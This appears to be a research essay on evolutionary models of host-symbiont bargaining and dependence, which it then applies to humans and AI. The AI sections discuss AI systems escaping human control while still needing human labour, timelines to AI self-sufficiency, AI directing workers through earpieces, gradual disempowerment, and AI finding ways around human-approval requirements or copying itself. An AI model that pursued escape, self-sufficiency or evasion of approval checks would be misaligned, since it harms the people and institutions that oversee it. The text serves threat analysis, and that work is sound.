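The result no longer held when hosts responded to the average help from their symbionts rather than to each one separately. All 25 symbionts in a host then received the same treatment, so those that gave least did best, and both sides soon stopped helping. Frean and Abraham point out that a host might reward individuals without being able to tell them apart. For example, a host that needs its symbionts to convert one compound into another could release a substance that is toxic only where the original compound remains.

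The model also assumes that symbionts can't leave. Frean and Abraham compare symbionts that can leave to workers who weigh a poor but secure job against the risks of looking for another. They don't calculate the effect of leaving, but their example can be extended to include it. If a symbiont could earn 1 by living elsewhere, the host would have to give 0.5 to keep it, leaving the host with 3.5 and the symbiont with 1. If the symbiont could earn 2 elsewhere, the host would have to give 0.75, leaving the host with 3.25 and the symbiont with 2. Hosts should therefore evolve ways to make leaving harder. The walls around rhizobia in root nodules may serve this purpose, though they may only help the plant absorb nitrogen.

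Real hosts probably can't give their symbionts as little as the simulated hosts did. When a host gives barely more than 0.25, a symbiont gains almost nothing by helping more, so selection for helpfulness becomes very weak. A host that gives less may also be able to support fewer symbionts. But the simulated hosts had to train a new random set of symbionts every generation, and hosts that inherited helpful symbionts could probably give even less.

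### Can slow evolution be an advantage?

The miser's advantage depends on the symbiont adapting faster than the host. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, had already found that the slower-evolving partner in a mutualism is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. The name plays on the Red Queen theory, in which coevolution favours fast-evolving species.

A simple game, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows how this can happen. Each partner is either generous or selfish. Two generous partners get 2 each, and two selfish ones get nothing. When a selfish partner meets a generous one, the selfish one gets 3 and the generous one gets 1. If most members of both species start out selfish, generous members do better, because they get 1 instead of nothing. The faster-evolving species becomes generous first. Members of the slower species then mostly meet generous partners,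 so they do better by staying selfish and getting 3 instead of 2. In a related book chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that slow evolution lets a species commit to a threat, much as a negotiator gains from being unable to back down.

But if most members of both species start out generous in this game, the faster-evolving species turns selfish first and gets the larger share. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that adding rewards to a model of mutualism can shift the advantage from the faster species to the slower one, or the reverse. Unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can do the same. According to *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, later modelling predicts that fast evolution is always an advantage when the symbiosis is antagonistic.

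Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give the slower partner a more elaborate strategy. Host and symbiont repeatedly choose whether to help, and each can respond to the previous round. An extortion strategy guarantees one player a fixed multiple of the other's gain, whatever the other does. A host that enforced a multiple of nine would take 90% of the joint gain. The symbiont's best response is still to help every time, because its own payoff rises with the host's.

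When hosts and symbionts evolved at similar rates in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, neither could extort the other. When symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first, but the hosts eventually evolved extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Evolving slowly also kept hosts from giving nothing to symbionts that always help. Giving nothing would have briefly gained the hosts even more, but the symbionts would then have stopped helping.

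None of these results depends on which partner lives inside the other. In Frean and Abraham's equations, a symbiont that adapted more slowly than its host could be the miser. Symbionts rarely have that advantage, because their generations are usually much shorter than their hosts'.

### How a partner loses the ability to leave

Frean and Abraham assume the symbiont can't leave. *Symbiosis through exploitation and the merger of lineages in evolution* (Law and Dieckmann, 1998) shows how a species could become trapped in a partnership that has never benefited it. In the model, two species can live apart or together. When together, an "exploiter" draws resources from a "victim". The victim can evolve defences that reduce the flow, and both species can evolve to produce offspring already paired with the other's offspring.

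If the victim can defend itself without any drawback, it evolves to block the flow of resources completely. The partnership then makes no difference to either species, and they don't start reproducing together. But if the defences make the victim more likely to die when it lives alone, free-living victims eventually die faster than they reproduce as the defences build up. Selection then favours victims whose offspring start life already paired with an exploiter, even though the exploiter still takes resources from them. The table gives the population sizes in one simulation.

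| | Exploiters | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Before evolution, without the other species | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Before evolution, with the other species | 7,001 | 1,154 |
| After evolution, without the other species | 4,500 | 212 |
| After evolution, with the other species | 5,482 | 2,531 |

In Law and Dieckmann's model, there were 4,500 victims before they met an exploiter. After evolution with exploiters there were 2,531, and removing the exploiters then reduced the number to 212. A biologist who saw only that last drop might conclude that the victims benefit from the exploiters. Law and Dieckmann therefore separate dependence from benefit. The victim has become dependent, because it does worse alone than it used to, but it has not benefited, because its population with exploiters is smaller than it was before they met.

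They see the same pattern in Jeon's amoebae, where the host is the victim. Before the amoebae adapted to their bacteria, 93% of amoeba clones were viable without them. Afterwards, only 7% were viable without the bacteria and 82% with them. In the model, however, a victim that could switch on its defences only while paired would not be harmed by them when living alone, and so would not become dependent.

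Adapting to life inside a host can also reduce a symbiont's ability to live outside it. *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* (Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman, 2024) describes experiments that repeatedly passed the squid symbiont *Vibrio fischeri* through a new species of squid. The bacteria adapted through mutations in a single regulatory gene, *binK*. The mutants were better at colonising the squid and avoiding its immune system, but worse at living outside a host. Selection can therefore weaken a symbiont's outside option quickly, long before its unused genes decay.

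Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025), in *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*, ask which partner becomes dependent first. In their model, hosts and symbionts can each give up some of their ability to reproduce alone so that joined pairs reproduce better. The symbiont population is larger and grows faster, so it produces more mutants and evolves faster. As a result, the symbiont becomes completely dependent while the host can still reproduce alone.

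The host's later evolution depends on births and deaths within the pairs. In the basic model, selection on the host's dependence stops, and the host keeps some independence. If partners sometimes die while paired, the host also becomes fully dependent, provided both species were dependent enough at the start. If paired partners can release free-living offspring, the host becomes less dependent again until it is fully independent.

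Dependence does not evolve if the environment has room for too few pairs. Athreya and colleagues calculated from their formula that room for 40 pairs would be sufficient with the values they used. Dependence failed to evolve with room for 10 pairs but evolved with room for 50.

They link the symbiont's faster evolution to the Red King effect, but in their model the symbiont's free-living population is larger after it becomes fully dependent than before, because pairs that split up keep releasing symbionts. The symbiont has lost its outside option, though, and the model leaves out sanctions and similar strategies that might exploit this. Some natural partnerships also don't follow the predicted order. For example, the giant tubeworm's bacteria can live without it.

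### When symbionts exploit their hosts

Lynch and colleagues study partners that already can't live apart. Suppose a mutation makes a symbiont more helpful. It raises the host's reproduction by a small fraction α but lowers the symbiont's own reproduction, relative to other symbionts in the same host, by a small fraction β. Selection among hosts favours the mutation, but selection among symbionts within a host opposes it.

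How well selection works depends on population size, as in Kimura's formula for the chance that a mutation spreads to a whole population. With *N* hosts and *K* symbionts in each, selection among hosts makes the helpful mutation e^(2*N*α) times as likely to spread as one that reverses it. Selection within hosts multiplies this ratio by e^(−2*K*β).

Symbionts can also move between hosts. Let *m* be the chance that a host picks up one symbiont from elsewhere in a given generation. This exposes symbionts to more competitors, and the effect is the same as raising *K* to *K* + 2*Nm*. The combined odds are

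e^(2[*N*α − β(*K* + 2*Nm*)])

Selection favours helpfulness overall when the exponent is positive, which means when *N*α is greater than β(*K* + 2*Nm*). Rearranged, the condition is

*N* > β*K* / (α − 2*m*β)

If α is no greater than 2*m*β, no host population is large enough. The table shows the threshold for hosts with 1,000 symbionts each.

| Chance that a host picks up an outside symbiont | α = β/10 | α = β | α = 10β |
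|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (purely vertical transmission) | 10,000 hosts | 1,000 hosts | 100 hosts |
| 0.25 | never | 2,000 hosts | 105 hosts |
| 0.5 | never | never | 111 hosts |
| 1 | never | never | 125 hosts |

When selection is equally strong on both partners, a little horizontal transmission has a large effect. If one host in four picks up a single newcomer to join its 1,000 symbionts, the host population needed for symbionts to evolve to serve the host doubles. If half the hosts pick one up, symbionts never evolve to serve the host, however many hosts there are.

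The threshold marks where selection changes direction, and the change can be gradual. Suppose α and β are both 0.0001, transmission is purely vertical, and mutation is equally likely in both directions. With 2,000 hosts, twice the threshold, the symbionts would carry the helpful version at about 55% of the relevant sites in their DNA, compared with 50% by chance. With 10,000 hosts, they would carry it at about 86%.

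Several other factors favour exploitation. When symbionts increase their numbers within a host, selection there becomes more effective, which helps selfish variants. When symbionts mutate quickly, helpful mutations at different sites interfere with each other, so it takes a larger host population to make the symbionts cooperate. The host also evolves to extract more from its symbionts, but these gains often only cancel what the symbionts take, leaving neither partner better off than before they began to adapt to each other. Lynch and colleagues conclude that enslaving a symbiont for the host's benefit requires "a narrow mix of population-biological features".

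Lynch and colleagues add that their model gives symbionts no way to enslave hosts. A symbiont can evolve to take resources, but nothing in the model makes hosts evolve to provide more. They find it hard to see how this could happen, since selection among hosts ultimately determines which symbionts survive.

That argument is strong for the partnerships in the model, but the model leaves out the conditions that produce the best evidence of symbiont influence. Its hosts are asexual, so symbionts can't kill sons or suppress pollen. All its hosts carry symbionts, so *Wolbachia* would have no uninfected eggs to destroy. Even where symbionts do manipulate hosts in these ways, hosts often evolve resistance rather than coming to serve the symbiont.

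### Why the models disagree

In Frean and Abraham's model, a symbiont that gives more gets more back from the host. In Lynch and colleagues' model, a host treats all its symbionts the same, so one that gives less always has an advantage over its neighbours, and only competition among hosts can favour helpful symbionts.

This also explains why fast evolution has opposite effects. When the host rewards individual symbionts, fast-evolving ones soon provide whatever level of help those rewards make worthwhile. Otherwise, they evolve more quickly to take from the host.

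The two models give similar results when their assumptions are similar. In Frean and Abraham's model, hosts picked up new symbionts every generation, and cooperation disappeared when hosts responded only to average help. Lynch and colleagues likewise predict that extensive horizontal transmission leads to exploitation unless selection on the host is much stronger. They also note that Frean and Abraham's result comes from a model in which partners separate completely and hosts favour some symbionts over others.

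A host can get its symbionts to help it in two ways. It can reward those that contribute, or it can pass them to its offspring in a population large enough for hosts with helpful symbionts to outcompete the others. A host that does neither will probably be exploited.

### Which partnerships fit which model?

Legumes fit Frean and Abraham's assumptions best, because soybeans penalise individual nodules that fix no nitrogen. Two strains that share a nodule fit Lynch and colleagues' model better, since the strain that gives less can escape the penalty.

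The bobtail squid screens the bacteria it takes in, but it also regularly releases them. Frean and Abraham's model predicts that symbionts that can leave get better terms, which fits the evidence that the squid's bacteria benefit. This is only one case, and the benefit seems to be shelter rather than something the squid provides in return for light.

Frean and Abraham wanted to explain why so few symbionts had been shown to benefit from their hosts. Hoang and colleagues later found no significant effect on average, as one would expect if symbionts gained barely more from their hosts than they lost, but 20 comparisons are too few to test the model. One of Frean and Abraham's examples is doubtful. They saw no evidence that plants give carbon to certain root fungi in return for nutrients, but Sørensen and colleagues describe plants trading carbon for phosphate and nitrogen with fungi of this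 kind.

Corals are harder to classify, because it isn't clear that they reward the individual algae that give the most. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses* suggests that the Red King model may need changes before it can describe a coral colony, which interacts with a great many algal cells at once. *Paramecium* combines features of both models, because it passes its algae to its offspring and may also reward the more productive algae.

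*Buchnera* and other strictly inherited symbionts are closer to Lynch and colleagues' model. An aphid has no known way to reward one *Buchnera* cell over its neighbours, but *m* is practically zero. If *K* is roughly 1,900, the number of *Buchnera* cells that a pea aphid egg receives, and selection is equally strong on both partners, the bacteria should evolve to serve the aphid in any population of more than about 1,900 aphids. Many aphid populations are surely larger.

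The "narrow mix" may therefore be fairly common among insects that inherit their symbionts, even if it is rare among symbioses in general. The calculation is rough because the number of *Buchnera* changes greatly as an aphid grows and the relative strength of selection on the two partners is hard to measure.

### What the models leave out

Neither model lets a host replace its symbiont with a different species or take over the symbiont's work. In Frean and Abraham's model, replacement would make little difference to a trapped symbiont, which already gets almost nothing, but it would matter more to one that could leave. If such a symbiont reduced the host's payoff by 0.75, to 3.25, a rival that left the host with 3.5 would be the better partner. In Lynch and colleagues' model, replacement would probably limit exploitation, because hosts that acquired a less exploitative symbiont would outcompete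 the rest.

The partners in both models also lack foresight. Hosts become misers only because stingier hosts leave more offspring, up to a point. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* describes games in which a leader faces followers that evolve, and the leader may either ignore their evolution or take it into account when it chooses. A host that could anticipate its partner's evolution could offer just over 0.25 from the start.

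Foresight would help the symbiont more. If it refused to help any host that gave less than 0.75, a host that understood this would give 0.75, because it would then get 3.25 instead of nothing. The symbiont would get 2 instead of almost nothing. This works only if the symbiont can keep refusing lower offers, which a symbiont that always adapts to the host's offer can't do.

The models have no binding agreements either. A miserly host and its symbiont together get about 3.75, but they would get 6 if the host helped fully. The host would lose about 0.75 and the symbiont would gain about 3. If the symbiont could promise to return, say, 1.5 of its gain in some other form, both would be better off.

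## In what scenarios are humans necessary to AI systems but not in control?

People, and possibly AI systems, can plan ahead and make binding agreements, unlike the partners in these models. People still do much of the work that keeps AI systems running, including making chips, building power plants and repairing both. If AI systems escaped human control, they might still need this work for years or decades.

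People control AI systems if they can decide what the systems do and can stop or replace them. They could lose control suddenly if AI systems took power while still relying on human labor. They could also lose it slowly, as companies and governments handed over decisions that AI systems made faster or better, until nobody could easily take them back.

### How soon could AI systems do without people?

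In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems will stop needing human work. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient if they have the mines, factories, chip plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing in number without human labour. If a plague killed everyone, such systems would keep their power plants running, repair what broke and eventually mine quartz for new chips. Cotra thinks AI systems would probably need to be self-sufficient to drive humanity extinct, because otherwise they would destroy the human labour they depend on.

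She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that inadequate software is the main reason humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of these robots, so better AI would have bodies to operate. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, while a robot prototype might run for an hour or two on one charge and need repairs after a few days. Even after someone built a robot with all the abilities of a person, Lee would expect another 10 to 20 years to pass before there were 100 million or more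 cheap, repairable ones.

He bases this partly on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he watched small robots deliver lunches on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere.

Chip making depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that AI chips are so scarce that companies will find it profitable to train AI systems on this knowledge. She thinks more capable systems might work out the rest by reading and by trial and error. She adds that AI systems might bypass humanoid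 robots by designing tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee accepts that sufficiently capable AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades.

### Cameras and earpieces

Lee and Cotra agree that AI systems could run a society long before robots can do everything. An AI system would make all the high-level decisions, and people wearing cameras and earpieces would carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before AI systems are self-sufficient, though he doubts people would tolerate it.

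Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI system would need. Cotra thinks it might need only thousands, working alongside millions of robots and doing the odd jobs left over in almost fully automated factories. Lee isn't sure of the number but thinks it would be tens of millions, because someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables and do the 1% of a mining job that a machine can't. These jobs are spread around the world, so if the AI system needs a resource from a mine in Chile, it needs someone at that mine. Lee also argues that if a thousand workers were enough, the AI system could replace them all with robots, even ones that broke down every week and had to be replaced.

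Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants researchers to track this number because AI systems that needed only a few thousand people could rely on people they had coerced or who had willingly joined their side.

Even under Lee's estimate of 40 million workers, most individuals would be easy to replace, because the AI system would need only one in 200 of the about 8 billion people alive. If anyone could do the work anywhere, a strike would fail unless more than 99.5% of humanity refused to work. The AI system would need people without needing any particular person, much as a host can need a function without needing the symbiont that performs it. Workers would have more leverage if they were the only ones near an important mine, or if they had skills that others lacked. But skills would give them less leverage if they worked with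 the earpiece, because the AI system would supply the knowledge.

### What AI systems still need from people

The table lists the main kinds of work that AI systems still depended on at the end of 2026. Most of the examples come from Cotra and Lee.

| What AI systems need | What people still do |
|---|---|
| Chips | Adjust and repair complex machines, partly from unwritten knowledge |
| Raw materials | Finish the parts of mining that machines can't |
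| Power and networks | Build and maintain power plants, and replace cables in awkward places |
| Robots | Build and repair them, and demonstrate tasks for them to learn |
| Research | Choose goals and complete the projects that AI systems can't |
| Legal authority | Approve decisions and take responsibility for mistakes |

Robots that could do the physical work are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot software, tracks five sets of test tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of software built specifically for robots. But robots are still slow, and most of the tasks that use real robots remain unsolved.

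Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Success at such tasks depends heavily on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that models mostly failed when they had to move each joint, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that researchers had already trained.

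In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a model for controlling robots. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model of this type. Its success rate rose from 0 to 93% at closing a toolbox lid and from 0 to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them in the order the line needed, with 96% success. DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and did not disclose how many attempts the robot made. At that rate, the robot would leave about 40 mistakes per 1,000 brackets for someone to fix. This resembles the future Lee expects, in which robots do 95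 to 99% of a job and people do the rest.

Robots can also do some tasks that seemed to require a sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer said he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to be impossible without force sensors. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. They had learned from hundreds of demonstrations in which a person operated the robot remotely, so they still depended on people for training.

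Cotra said she would expect a longer wait for self-sufficient AI if general-purpose robotics didn't progress, but the field clearly has. Lee wanted to see robots that are cheaper, easier to repair and more numerous, and success rates don't measure how long a robot lasts or what repairs cost. But Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, likens a Google robot model from July 2023 to GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, five years before capable coding agents. The same interval would put capable robot agents in about 2028, but making and maintaining millions of robots would take longer.

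### Institutions that needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies have served people partly because they needed people. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and productive. A government that depends on soldiers and police can't treat them or the population they come from too badly, because the soldiers and police might refuse orders or let the government fall. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces.

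As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Their governments depend less on citizens, tend to respond to them less, and can use their wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. AI could put many more governments in this position if it generated most of the tax revenue and did the work of soldiers and officials. Governments could share the proceeds with citizens who had lost their jobs, but those citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their work.

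David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," but history suggests that it can still get very bad. For thousands of years, ordinary people grew the food and fought the wars but had almost no say in government. Duvenaud says this changed because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power came to have better armies and more productive economies. If he is right, people gain influence when states need them to think and act for themselves. Workers who follow instructions from an earpiece don't need to do either, so being necessary might bring them little influence.

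Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, doubts that good treatment depends so directly on leverage, meaning the power to defend favourable terms. Welfare and charity have grown over the past few centuries, even after smaller, more technological armies should have made a popular revolt less threatening. Leicht therefore expects habits and shared norms to sustain institutions for a while after people lose their leverage. But the few who still mattered to the economy might stop identifying with everyone else and begin to resent the cost of supporting them. The rest would then have no way to restore what they had lost. Leicht cites the United States' cut to foreign aid as an example of how even cheap programmes with large reported benefits can be vulnerable.

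### Could people earn most of the income?

Some economic models suggest that being necessary can be worth a great deal, even if AI systems do most of the thinking. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) models people and AI systems solving problems, which are pieces of work that someone will pay for, such as interpreting a medical scan. Each solved problem is worth 1. The table shows how income depends on what is scarce when an AI system can solve 90% of the problems it tries.

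| Situation | Price of computing power per problem | Price of a problem to work on | Who earns the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| More problems than computing power | 0.9 | 0 | Owners of computing power, and people whose work saves it |
| More computing power than problems, and AI can work alone | 0 | 0.9 | Mostly whoever owns the problems |
| More computing power than problems, and every problem needs a person | 0 | 0 | Workers |

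In the last case, computing power is so plentiful that competition drives its price to zero. Human time is then the only scarce input, so workers receive all the income. They may contribute judgement or a physical act, or just be the person held responsible. Garicano's example is radiology. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and within a year AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet in 2025 demand and wages for radiologists were at record highs, because real cases vary and someone has to be liable for errors.

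In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, which Garicano builds on, Ide and Talamàs (2023) find that total output is lower when AI can only advise people than when it can also work alone, because some computing power stands idle. In their model, the least knowledgeable workers do best when AI can only advise, but the most knowledgeable earn more when it can work alone. The most knowledgeable workers and the owners of the idle computing power would therefore gain from making AI autonomous.

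Garicano's result depends on competition among the owners of AI. Suppose an hour of human work produces 100 with AI's help, and the worker could get 10 some other way. If many owners compete for too few workers, pay rises towards 100. If one AI system is the only employer and more people are willing to work than it needs, pay falls towards 10. AI needs people equally in both cases. A society run by a single AI system through earpieces would be much closer to the second case. Workers in the model are also free to turn down jobs and to keep what they earn, which an AI system in control might not allow.

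In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens when AI can do all valuable work, including physical work, and computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when that work increases or becomes ever more valuable. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it. Hospitality and design may be supplementary.

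In the model, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. They can also keep some supplementary work that isn't worth automating. In either case, nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to do the same work with computers. Labour's share of total income then cannot exceed

*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the economy's computing power and *H* is the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain. At 10¹⁷ each, *H* for 8 billion people would be 8 × 10²⁶. If the world's computers had ten times that capacity, labour would receive at most an eleventh of all income (about 9%), and if they had a thousand times that capacity, at most 0.1%. Restrepo puts the capacity of today's computers at only about 10²¹, so by this measure the decline is a long way off. But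 AI systems may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job, in which case *H* would be smaller and the decline would come sooner.

Necessary workers may do very well before AI replaces them. While AI can't do a skill's last essential task, people with the skill earn a premium because nothing else can replace them. If computing power is plentiful and only a method for automating that task is missing, their pay drops suddenly when someone finds one. High pay may therefore be a poor sign of how long workers will remain necessary.

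*We Won't be Missed* depends on the assumption that AI can eventually do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task stays beyond AI, human labour remains necessary however much computing power there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the lasting bottleneck will be people checking AI's work and taking responsibility for it. Without this, AI systems could produce large amounts of output that looks useful but isn't. But people need these checks to make sure that AI serves them, and AI systems with their own goals might have no use for such checks.

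People might also keep earning because customers prefer a human performer or waiter. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference could push labour's share of income towards 100%, if people tired of machine-made goods as they became plentiful. It concludes that this probably won't happen, because land and other resources would stay scarce too, and a concert by human performers would take time away from far better machine-made entertainment. These jobs would in any case depend on what human customers wanted, so they would give people no leverage over AI systems that had stopped serving those customers.

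### How income, influence and control come apart

A person can earn a lot from a necessary job without making any real decisions. If a radiologist approves every diagnosis an AI system makes, the AI system is making the decisions, even though the law still requires the radiologist and the hospital still pays them. The radiologist has control only if they can tell when the system is wrong and overrule it.

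Ownership doesn't guarantee control either. Duvenaud points to kings who had absolute power but became figureheads with little freedom to act. People could similarly own the AI economy on paper without controlling it. Leicht asks what would stop others from seizing computing power from owners who have no other leverage. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay wealthy through investments or state payments while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Restrepo's model allows for this. If human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources, total wages never fall below their pre-AI level, even after growth no longer depends on human work.

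People can also have more or less political influence than their income or necessity would suggest. Someone with no job can still vote, although the vote means less if politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. A group whose work is essential has little influence if it can't organise. Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments may use AI to predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on them. An AI system that directed people through cameras and earpieces could see and hear much of what they did, making it hard for them to plan a strike in secret.

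Legal authority is an especially fragile source of leverage because it depends on the control that people would be trying to keep. An AI system needs a human signature only as long as courts and police enforce the rule that requires one. If people lost control of those institutions, the need for a signature could disappear very quickly, whereas the need for someone to repair a power line would last until a robot could do it.

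## How far does the evidence from endosymbionts carry over to humans and AI?

Several biologists have compared people's future with the position of mitochondria, which cells need but largely control. In *Mitochondrial Singularity* (2013), the microbiologist and novelist Joan Slonczewski suggests that people may be becoming the mitochondria of their machines. Slonczewski compares the way people have handed over memory to writing and then to computers with the way mitochondria lost genes to the nucleus. Most people can no longer remember a seven-digit number long enough to dial it. About 1,500 of the genes still work in the nucleus, so the cell kept the abilities the mitochondria lost. Slonczewski notes that people still turn the machines on and off, at least sometimes, and leaves open what essential contribution will remain human.

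The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that people and AI could come to depend on each other so closely that natural selection acts on them as a unit, as it does on a cell. People might supply energy and reproduction while AI coordinated information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Hochberg told the institute that this need not be threatening, because many past evolutionary transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. However, a cell's stability doesn't show that its mitochondria benefited from the merger.

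Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three ways such a merger might begin.

- AI systems that don't reproduce could persist as infrastructure, learning from their users and changing which people do well.
- AI systems could copy themselves and evolve as separate lineages, then form partnerships with people.
- Children could inherit AI systems shaped by their parents' use, perhaps because the law required it.

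Persistent infrastructure alone would not make people and AI reproduce as a unit, but AI that evolves or is inherited could. Selection would then not depend on which partner had created the other. People could end up like mitochondria, in what Rainey calls an "essential but subordinate role". The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey describes conditions for such a transition but does not predict one.

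### Is partnership the only arrangement that lasts?

Some people draw a more hopeful lesson from the same biology. They argue that AI systems can't remain people's enemies, slaves, prisoners or rulers for long if people are to keep a meaningful role. In nature, they say, the only lasting relationships between very different organisms were endosymbiotic ones, in which neither side could survive without the other. They therefore want to build mutual dependence into AI. For example, no AI system could move money or launch weapons without approval from several human-supervised systems running different code.

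The biological part of this argument suffers from survivorship bias, because mitochondria are among the partners that lasted and many others did not. For example, most of the Japanese cicada species that Matsuura and colleagues examined have lost *Hodgkinia*.

Relationships other than endosymbiosis also last. Flowering plants and their insect pollinators have coexisted for more than 100 million years without living inside each other, and parasites have exploited hosts for at least as long. The endosymbioses that have lasted don't support the idea of shared power either. *Buchnera* has survived for more than 100 million years without being able to leave the aphid's cells.

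*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* makes the broader claim that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. The same objection applies, because a party that lost a conflict completely may no longer exist to be counted.

Deliberately making an AI system depend on human approval could still be useful while people control the systems that enforce that dependence. But a host can escape a symbiont's toxin by evolving resistance, and an AI system could look for a way around the need for approval. Companies might also remove the approval step because it slowed them down.

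### Who is the host?

At present, AI fits the role of symbiont better than people do. It runs on electricity and hardware that human society provides, and people decide which models to train, copy and retire. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will keep control of AI reproduction at least initially, because they allocate the computing power. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that AI development counts as domesticated evolution as long as people set the benchmarks and control reproduction.

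Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that AI breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. *The Selfish Machine* agrees that AI could become a grave danger if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

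If people are the host, the biological evidence is a warning to AI systems that being necessary may not protect their bargaining power. A company may need AI but still be able to switch from one model to another, much as a cicada can replace *Hodgkinia* with a fungus. If AI systems ran the economy and people worked inside it, the warning would apply to people.

In biology, a host usually surrounds its symbiont and has longer generations, and it often controls the symbiont's reproduction. If people lost control of AI and the two swapped roles, these features could be split between them.

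| Feature of a typical host | Who has it today | Who would have it if AI systems ran the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounds and supplies its partner | Human society | The AI-run economy |
| Controls its partner's reproduction | People | Possibly neither |
| Has longer generations | People | People |

Evidence that hosts control their symbionts therefore doesn't by itself show what AI systems would do to people. Whether it carries over depends on which feature gives the host its advantage.

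### Replacement and exit

Replaceability matters for people too, probably more than it does for symbionts. An insect can replace its bacterium only if it happens to encounter a suitable microbe, whereas AI developers deliberately look for substitutes for human workers. They can identify the most expensive human tasks, test machines alongside the people who do them, and copy a successful system many times.

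Higher pay for human workers also gives AIs more reason to search for a replacement. Suppose an AI-run company could spend 300 once to replace some workers with something that costs nothing to run. If the workers receive 10 a year, the replacement takes 30 years to pay for itself. If they use their bargaining power to get 50 a year, it takes six, so using that power may cause them to lose it sooner. A symbiont that takes more from its host also makes a substitute more valuable, but that doesn't make a suitable microbe arrive sooner.

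People have a better outside option than most obligate symbionts, at least for now. *Buchnera* can't live without the aphid, while people lived without AI until recently. Judging by the models, being able to leave should improve people's terms, as long as they have somewhere to go. A worker who quits one AI-run company gains little if AI systems also control the other employers, the farmland and the power supply.

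People could lose the option of living without AI even if they never chose to give it up. In Law and Dieckmann's model, a victim became dependent on its exploiter because the defences it had evolved made living alone harder. Similarly, a country that adapted its hospitals, farms and power grid to AI might eventually be unable to run them without it. Meanwhile, AI systems might become self-sufficient and so gain the option of doing without people.

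### Rewards for good treatment

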